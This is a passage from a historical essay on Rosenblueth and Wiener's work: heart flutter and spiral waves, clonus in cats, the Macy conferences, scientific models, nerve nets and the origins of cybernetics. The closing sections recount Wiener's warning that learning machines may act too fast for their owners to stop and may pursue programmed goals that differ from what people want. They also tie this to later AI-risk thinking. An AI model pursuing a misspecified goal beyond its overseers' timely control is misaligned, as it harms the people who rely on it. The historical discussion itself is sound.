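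The theorem depends on the assumption that waves always travel at the same speed. Hastings and Sussman (2020), in *On the Initiation of Spiral Waves in Excitable Media*, explain that the speed of a real wave front depends on its curvature. A sharply curved front must excite more tissue ahead than a flat one, so it moves more slowly. Excitation in a very small patch dies out without starting a wave, and the patch is then refractory for a while. If a wave from a larger patch runs into it, the refractory patch blocks part of the front, which can then form a C-shape with two free ends that curl into spirals.

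Hastings and Sussman found such cases in computer simulations of a standard pair of equations for excitable tissue. In one set of 1,000 trials, each starting from up to 35 randomly placed excited patches, activity lasted to the end of the run in 37 trials. They knew of no earlier published challenge to the 1946 result. Their simulations did not model a particular heart, but one counterexample that depends on a realistic feature of waves is enough to show that the theorem should not guide expectations about real tissue.

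Other scientists had long since shown that rotating waves, once formed, need no obstacle to keep turning. Glass notes that Wiener and Rosenblueth had missed this possibility, and that spiral waves in uniform chemical mixtures drew attention to it in the 1960s and 1970s. Winfree called the rotating tip of such a wave in heart muscle a rotor. He predicted that a stimulus of the right strength, delivered at the right moment between beats, would create a pair of rotors turning in opposite directions, while stimuli just outside that range would produce only a few extra beats. Experiments on healthy dog ventricles supported the prediction, and researchers using voltage-sensitive dyes later saw spiral waves on the surface of intact rabbit hearts.

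The refractory period also varies with how long the tissue has rested since the previous wave, and so does the speed of the next wave. In 1988 Lawrence Frame and Michael Simson sent waves round rings of dog heart muscle and found complex fluctuations from one circuit to the next, whereas the 1946 model gives the same time, L/u, for every circuit. Glass and his colleagues extended the model to include these effects of rest, and their equations produced similar fluctuations when they made the ring smaller. Even with all these corrections, a wave can continue only if the tissue ahead of it has recovered.

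### Clonus in cats

In the summer of 1946, Wiener and Rosenblueth investigated whether clonus was a form of hunting, the oscillation of a feedback system. A tap stretches a muscle and excites sense endings inside it. Impulses travel along a sensory nerve to the spinal cord, cross a synapse and return along a motor nerve, and the muscle contracts. The contraction relieves the stretch, the impulses decrease, and the muscle relaxes until the load stretches it again. If the response is strong and late enough, the cycle repeats.

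They studied the quadriceps, the large muscle at the front of the thigh, mostly in cats. They first decerebrated the animal under ether to remove the influence of the higher brain, and later cut the spinal cord at chest level. They detached the muscle at one end and fixed it to a lever under a known tension. This let them record either its force at a constant length or its shortening under a constant load, while an oscillograph recorded its electrical activity. In many experiments they used strychnine to heighten the reflexes. They loaded the muscle until a tap set off clonus, then tracked the rate and size of the swings and the tension around which the muscle swung.

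The rate of clonus depended much less on the load than they had expected. A weight on a spring bounces at a rate proportional to √(k/m), where k is the stiffness of the spring and m is the mass, so four times the mass halves the rate. Clonus did not follow this rule, and Wiener concluded that the properties of the loop of nerve, muscle and synapse largely set its rhythm.

To calculate the rhythm, they combined data on how single pulses passed through each part of the loop with engineers' methods for finding the rate at which a servomechanism hunts. Those methods work best on linear systems, in which doubling the input doubles the output and a steady oscillation has the shape of a sine wave. The number of impulses in the motor nerve did not follow that shape, but its logarithm came much closer, so they did the analysis on a logarithmic scale.

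The physiological argument for this choice was that influences on a nerve cell seemed to multiply rather than add. If one influence doubles the number of impulses and another halves it, they cancel, and on a logarithmic scale they become +log 2 and −log 2, which add to zero. Wiener described complete inhibition as multiplication by zero, and zero has no logarithm, so the scale works only while some impulses are getting through.

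The calculation gave about 13.9 contractions a second. The observed rates ranged from 7 to 30 but were mostly between 12 and 17. In a simplified loop that only delays and reverses the signal, a correction that arrives half a cycle late adds to the error. If the response is strong enough to sustain oscillation, the frequency is 1 / (2 × delay), which does not depend on the load. A delay of 36 milliseconds gives 1 / 0.072, or 13.9 cycles a second. The real calculation was more complicated, because muscle and nerve also change the shape of a pulse.

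Wiener called the agreement excellent. It is impressive in that the number came from single pulses and was not fitted to the clonus. But a single figure is a weak test when the observations vary more than fourfold. In the simplified loop, rates of 7 and 30 would need delays of about 71 and 17 milliseconds, and conduction along the same nerves probably doesn't vary that much between cats. A stronger test would have measured the delay in each animal and predicted that animal's rate.

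The muscle's tension also drifted slowly during clonus, and the size of the swings changed even more slowly. Wiener proposed treating the loop's properties as fixed over each short stretch, then letting them change gradually, as astronomers do with slow changes in planetary orbits. He thought a loop of only two nerve cells set the timing, while slower processes in longer chains of cells adjusted the loop's strength. This part of the analysis was unfinished in 1947.

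The clonus paper was published only after both men had died, in the fourth volume of Wiener's collected works, *Cybernetics, science, and society* (1985), edited by the mathematician Pesi Masani. Wiener, Rosenblueth and García Ramos are listed as coauthors. By then, the debate about clonus had moved to a different question.

### A reflex loop or a rhythm in the spinal cord?

Walsh in 1976 and Dimitrijevic and colleagues in 1980 studied clonus in patients and questioned whether the reflex loop sets its rhythm. Both studies pointed instead to a mechanism within the central nervous system. On this view, a group of nerve cells in the spinal cord can produce a rhythm by itself, and the stretch only starts it. *Diagnostic Nerve Block to Guide Botulinum Neurotoxin Type A Injection for Clonus*, a 2024 article on treating spasticity, still describes the mechanism as debated.

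Much of the argument about ankle clonus concerns the opposing muscle at the shin. A reflex loop through the calf muscles needs only those muscles, and some recordings show no activity in the shin muscle. Others do, which suggests that a generator in the spinal cord drives both. The two kinds of recording may come from patients whose clonus has different causes.

The cat experiments do not exclude a generator in the cord. The cut at chest level removed the influence of the brain but left intact the part of the cord that controls the hind legs. Wiener took the small effect of the load as a sign that nerve delays set the rhythm, but a central generator would also be fairly insensitive to load. The calculated 13.9 a second is better evidence for the loop, because the central theory gives no reason why measurements of the reflex path should yield that number. Human clonus also favours the loop,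 since it tends to be faster at the wrist than at the ankle, where impulses have farther to travel.

Cutting the sensory nerve roots would help decide the matter, because it opens the loop while leaving the spinal cord intact. If the rhythm survived, the loop could not be generating it. If the rhythm stopped, the result would be less decisive, because a generator in the cord might need sensory signals to stay active.

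### The synapse, and what counted as a test of feedback

The clonus analysis had treated the synapse as a coincidence detector, in which a nerve cell fires only if enough impulses reach it within a short time. In 1949 Wiener and Rosenblueth published a statistical analysis of synaptic excitation with Pitts and García Ramos. Another illustrative calculation shows how such a cell can multiply its inputs. Suppose ten endings reach a cell, each independently active with probability p, and the cell fires if at least two are active. The firing probability is about 0.0043 at p = 0.01 and about 0.016 at p = 0.02, so doubling p nearly quadruples it. For small p the firing probability is roughly proportional to p², so its logarithm rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of p, which is the kind of relation the clonus calculation required.

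Neither this analysis nor the heart model tested feedback in the 1943 paper's sense. Synapses are components of reflex loops, but also of nerve circuits that don't correct errors. In the heart model, a wave circles an obstacle and returns to where it began, but nothing in the muscle compares its present state with a target or acts to reduce the difference. The validity of the flutter model doesn't depend on the feedback theory of purpose.

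The clonus experiments did test feedback, but only in a spinal reflex. Cutting a cat's spinal cord at chest level disconnects its hind legs from the cerebellum, so clonus in such an animal cannot test the 1943 suggestion that the cerebellum damps feedback. Clonus is also involuntary, so even a perfect match between calculated and observed rates would have shown only that a spinal reflex can oscillate like a badly adjusted servomechanism. Testing the theory's account of reaching for a glass of water would have required an animal or a person that was trying to reach something.

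## What the work contributed to cybernetics and to ideas about machine minds

The feedback argument spread well beyond Boston before anyone had tested it on a voluntary movement. Rosenblueth presented it in New York in 1942, at the meeting on inhibition that Cannon could not attend. His listeners included Warren McCulloch, who was studying the organization of the brain's cortex and had already been in touch with Rosenblueth and Wiener. Frank Fremont-Smith, medical director of the Macy Foundation, had sent the invitation. Guzik Glantz names both men among the later recruits to the Harvard dinners, so Rosenblueth may have had friends in the audience.

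### From one talk to the Macy meetings

In Guzik Glantz's account, the audience was excited enough to plan a series of conferences on feedback and circular causation, which had to wait until the war ended. In Wiener's account, he and the mathematician John von Neumann first brought engineers, physiologists and mathematicians together at Princeton in the winter of 1943–44. Rosenblueth missed that meeting because he had just accepted the post in Mexico. McCulloch then arranged the first Macy meeting on feedback for the spring of 1946, with the Princeton group as its core.

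The two accounts are compatible if the series took its subject from Rosenblueth's talk and many of its participants from Princeton. According to Gaian Systems' *CCI 2.1. Organism and Artifact*, the series was first titled "Circular Causal and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems", which is close to the subject of his talk.

The meetings ran until 1953 and had about two dozen core members, including Rosenblueth. Members could interrupt a speaker at any point. The anthropologist Margaret Mead recalled that she broke a tooth during one meeting and didn't notice until afterward. Fremont-Smith wrote that the foundation stopped paying for discussion groups once they became cordial. Rosenblueth and Wiener reported the clonus results at the autumn meeting of 1946. This is the best-documented case of their Mexican experiments reaching the group, because Wiener described it only a year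 later.

The evidence for the 1943 paper's standing among the members is later and weaker. In a 1976 interview, Mead called it "the first great paper on cybernetics", and Gregory Bateson, also an anthropologist and her former husband, said it had solved the problem of purpose, a mystery since Aristotle. They were recalling events from thirty years earlier, and cybernetics had since become famous.

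Mead and Bateson also urged Wiener to apply the new ideas to society. He declined because he thought social conditions changed too often to provide long enough runs of comparable statistics. Steel industry figures from before and after the Bessemer process, for example, do not belong in one series. He had more confidence in experiments like those he was doing with Rosenblueth.

### A book written in Mexico

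Wiener got the commission for *Cybernetics* through a chance introduction. In the spring of 1947 he went to a mathematics conference in Nancy, and an MIT colleague, Giorgio de Santillana, introduced him to Freymann, a publisher at the Paris firm Hermann et Cie, who asked him for the book. Wiener was especially pleased that Freymann was Mexican, because Wiener was writing the book and doing much of the research in Mexico.

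Wiener dedicated the book to Rosenblueth, "for many years my companion in science", and described it in the first sentence as the outcome of a programme the two men had carried on for more than a decade. He wrote that "we" had chosen the name cybernetics, from the Greek for steersman. The name honoured both the steering engines of ships and James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 paper on governors, the devices that regulate engine speed.

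The first sentence overstates the collaboration's role. The material on reflexes and nerves came from the joint work, but the statistical theory of prediction and much of Wiener's thinking about information came from his war research with Bigelow. Wiener measured information by the number of decisions between two equally likely alternatives, so picking one of eight equally likely messages takes three decisions. He acknowledged that Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, and the statistician R. A. Fisher had arrived at the idea at about the same time.

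About three years after publication, TIME's *Come the Revolution* described the book as a classic and Wiener as a prophet to whom hard-headed businessmen listened. The occasion was a management society's dinner in Manhattan, where he was guest of honour. That audience cared about automation, so its interest is little evidence of the physiology's influence.

By 1961 Wiener feared that readers would find the book commonplace. He also thought that the simple linear feedbacks it had started from were proving much less simple and less linear than they had seemed. He and Rosenblueth had already met this difficulty in the clonus experiments, which was why they had worked with logarithms. He did not mention the cat experiments at this point, so any connection between them and his later work on nonlinear systems is an inference.

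### What a model is for

Rosenblueth and Wiener published "The Role of Models in Science" in October 1945, a few months after Wiener's first stay in Mexico. Guzik Glantz traces it to their long walks and their arguments in the laboratory. Its main claim, quoted by Podnieks (2018) in *Philosophy of Modeling*, is that no substantial part of the universe is simple enough for people to grasp and control directly, so scientists replace the part they are studying with a model of "similar but simpler structure". A formal model consists of ideas or equations, and a material model is a physical thing.

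The website Today in Science History reproduces the paper's joke: "The best material model of a cat is another, or preferably the same, cat." Its point is that a model that matches its object in every respect saves no effort. Asaro quotes a later passage with the same point, that another cat's brain is a truer model of a cat's brain than any electronic circuit could be, but presents the same technical difficulties.

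A machine can therefore be a good model of an animal for one question and useless for another. A servomechanism that oscillates around its target is a model of the rhythm of clonus, but not of how muscle uses oxygen. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, put this more exactly in 1965. He wrote that one object is a model of another for an observer to the extent that the observer can use it to answer questions that interest him. By that standard, calling a brain a computer, or a torpedo purposeful, is incomplete without saying which question the comparison is meant to answer.

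In the 1961 preface, Wiener described a way to build such a stand-in. A black box is a device of unknown structure whose output an engineer can measure. A white box is a circuit of known structure. The engineer feeds the same random electrical noise to the black box and to several white boxes, multiplies the black box's output by each white box's output, and averages each product over time. If the white boxes are properly chosen, each average gives the weight that white box should have in the combined copy.

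Suppose the black box's output is y = 3w₁ + 2w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the outputs of two white boxes. Suppose also that w₁² and w₂² each average 1 and that w₁w₂ averages 0. The average of y·w₁ is then 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 3, and the average of y·w₂ is 2. An engineer who adds the white boxes' outputs in those proportions reproduces the black box's behaviour, although the structure inside "may be vastly different".

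That is enough for an engineer who needs a replacement part, but it may not be enough for a physiologist. A reflex loop or a rhythm generator in the spinal cord could produce the same clonus, and a copy that matched the output would not show which one was at work. The same limit applies to digital representations of the human brain, which, according to *Building the Black Box* (2020), cyberneticians developed from an unnamed notion of inputs and outputs.

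Shalizi, in *Opening a Closed Box*, ranks the 1945 paper among the first self-conscious explanations of how and why scientists use models. The British psychologist Kenneth Craik had given an earlier one in 1943, when he defined a model as a physical system that works in the same way as the process it imitates. He too used an anti-aircraft predictor as an example, and Minsky cited him. Podnieks includes the 1945 paper among works that philosophers of modelling have neglected, so its direct influence on them was probably small.

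### Nerve nets, and the careers of Pitts and Selfridge

McCulloch and Walter Pitts published "A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity" in 1943, a few months after the paper on purpose. They treated a nerve cell as a switch that either fires or does not, depending on whether enough of its inputs are active. A cell with two inputs performs "and" if it needs both to be active, and "or" if it needs just one. An input that prevents firing supplies "not". A network of such cells can therefore carry out logical operations.

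They also allowed for delays and closed loops. A cell that needs one active input and sends its output back to itself will keep firing after a single pulse, and so stores a record that the pulse arrived. This loop is not negative feedback, because it has no target and no error. The method is also the opposite of the one in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), in which Rosenblueth and his colleagues looked only at behaviour from outside.

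Pitts had studied logic with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in Chicago and knew the mathematical biologists around Nicolas Rashevsky. He met Wiener and Rosenblueth only in 1943, when his friend Jerome Lettvin persuaded him to come to Boston. By then he and McCulloch had already begun their work on nerve nets. Wiener showed him vacuum tubes and explained that engineers could build his nerve circuits from them. The idea of a logical nerve net therefore came from Pitts's earlier work, not from the Mexican research. His part in the Mexican research, documented in the 1949 synapse paper, was statistical.

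Pitts's early work on pattern recognition had a different source, a device McCulloch was designing to let blind people read print by ear. The device had to produce much the same sound for a letter of any size, so McCulloch designed it to scan each letter at several magnifications. When the anatomist Gerhardt von Bonin saw the circuit diagram, he asked whether it showed the fourth layer of the visual cortex. McCulloch and Pitts took up the suggestion and in 1947 presented a theory in which the cortex runs through a set of transformations of an image about ten times a second. In 1959 Pitts, Lettvin, McCulloch and Humberto Maturana published a well-known study of nerve fibres in the frog's eye that respond to features such as small moving objects.

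Oliver Selfridge went from revising the theory of heart flutter to programming computers to recognize patterns. His 1959 paper "Pandemonium" describes layers of simple units. Some measure how strongly particular features are present, others add up the evidence for each letter, and a final unit picks the letter with the most support. The program improves by changing how much weight it gives to each feature. Nothing in this scheme depends on waves travelling through a sheet of muscle, and any influence of the Mexican heart work on his later ideas is conjecture.

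### Who founded cybernetics

Guzik Glantz traces cybernetics to Rosenblueth's discussion club at Harvard. She cites the French writer Pierre de Latil, who in 1953 called "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" the field's birth certificate, and she ranks McCulloch and Pitts's paper as the second text. Pickering traces "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" to the anti-aircraft predictor but credits Rosenblueth's thinking for its boldest step, applying the same analysis to machines, animals and people.

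Wiener's introduction supports both accounts of how cybernetics began. He called the book the product of a joint programme with Rosenblueth, but wrote that the war was the deciding factor in what they studied. The two men learned their way of working at the dinners and came to feedback through the gunnery problem. Neither account explains the logical nerve nets, so a historian who counts those as part of cybernetics must also count McCulloch and Pitts as founders.

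The Dutch physiologist Verveen wrote in *In Search of Processes* (1971) that the field began when Wiener and Bigelow, and McCulloch and Pitts, noticed how similar machines and organisms are. Leaving out Rosenblueth is hard to defend, since he matched what engineers call hunting to a human disorder. Verveen's point that feedback is much older than the field is stronger. Archimedes probably designed a water clock in which a float closed the supply pipe when the water rose and opened it when the water fell, which kept the outflow steady. The new step in the 1940s was to generalize negative feedback, and Rosenblueth has as good a claim to that as Wiener.

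The number of recent articles that call Rosenblueth a founder is weak evidence that he was one. Shalizi warns in his notes, *Arturo Rosenblueth Sterns (1900–1970)*, that most of the English-language articles he has found repeat Guzik Glantz's research with added commentary. They are not independent confirmation. Her archival work is strong on Rosenblueth's career, but the account of who contributed which idea comes largely from Wiener.

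The biologists Colin Pittendrigh and Ernst Mayr also said that cybernetics had deeply influenced them. Pittendrigh coined the term "teleonomy" in 1958 for apparent purpose in living things, and Mayr later redefined it. Mayr explained goal-directed behaviour by a genetic program, which is a different idea from error correction. Nahas argues that neither biologist's account kept the most distinctive features of the 1943 account.

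### Two views of thinking machines

Guzik Glantz also overstates the Macy group's role in writing that people first imagined artificial intelligence there. Wiener traced the idea of a reasoning machine to the seventeenth-century philosopher Leibniz, and Alan Turing had published his analysis of computing machines in 1936. Pickering also notes that the symbolic artificial intelligence of the 1950s modelled a brain that thinks, whereas cyberneticians had pictured one that acts on the world through feedback.

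Rosenblueth defined the mechanization of a psychological process in terms of observable behaviour, as in the 1943 paper. It meant building a machine whose behaviour we would attribute to a psychological process if a man had performed it. The definition does not require the machine to feel anything. But Guzik Glantz also quotes Rosenblueth's variation on Descartes, that we know we exist because we feel that we think. If so, people know their own minds through a feeling that no observer can infer from behaviour, and a machine could meet the definition without our knowing whether it had a mind in this sense.

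Rosenblueth returned to these questions in his last book, *Mind and Brain*, published in 1970, the year he died. In its introduction he recalled reading the mathematician Henri Poincaré on the philosophy of science as a schoolboy in Monterrey. Poincaré had left open how the mental processes behind knowledge take place, and Guzik Glantz suggests that this open question drew Rosenblueth to the study of the nervous system.

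Wiener's later writing is about what machines can do and whether people can control them. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it. He ranked machines by how far they can revise their own methods. The lowest kind follows a fixed policy, and the next improves its policy with experience. The brain can go further and reorganize itself into what is in effect a new machine. He expected brains to keep an advantage at some level for a long time but saw no definite limit to how far machines could advance. He did not discuss whether a machine feels that it thinks, so his view and Rosenblueth's could both be right.

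### The purpose put into the machine

Wiener's main example was a program that played checkers. It scored each possible move by adding up features of the resulting position, such as pieces gained and mobility, each multiplied by a weight. Between games it reviewed its record and changed the weights to fit the games it had won. With weights of 2 for pieces and 1 for mobility, a move that gains one piece but loses three units of mobility scores 2 − 3 = −1, and the program avoids it. If the program later raises the weight on pieces to 4, the same move scores +1. The programmer did not specify that move and may not know why the machine plays it. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs could beat their programmers.

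A fast machine of this kind can do damage before its owners understand what it is doing. Being able to switch it off is not enough, because they also have to know when to do so. Wiener compared the owners to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no signals about the position of his body. He had discussed the same disorder in *Cybernetics*, just before Rosenblueth's purpose tremor. The warning thus applies Wiener and Rosenblueth's account of voluntary movement to the people in charge of a machine, who are part of a feedback loop and fail when its signals reach them too late.

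Besides acting too fast, a machine can be dangerous because its programmed goal differs from what people want. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner by making more bottles than can be sold. A machine that learns to fight a nuclear war must train on a war game, because enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and destroy the country. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it is running must check beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they want, and not just "a colorful imitation of it".

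In 1943 he and his co-authors had called a torpedo's purpose intrinsic. By 1960 he was separating the goal a machine pursues from the goal its makers had in mind, which brought him closer to Hans Jonas's view of the torpedo. He also compared intelligent machines to slaves. Owners want a slave to be both clever and obedient, and he thought that nobody could be completely both. Wiener developed his ideas further in lectures at Yale in January 1962, which he reworked into a short book, *God & Golem, Inc.*

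Much of the recent interest in the warning comes from people rediscovering it. A contributor to the forum LessWrong wrote in *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* that they were struck by how strongly it overlapped with themes from the forum's discussions of AI risk. The computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes the sentence about purpose in *Human Compatible* (2019) and makes the problem central to the book. Wiener wanted people to be sure of the purpose before they started the machine, while Russell proposes machines that stay uncertain about what people want and keep learning it from how people behave.
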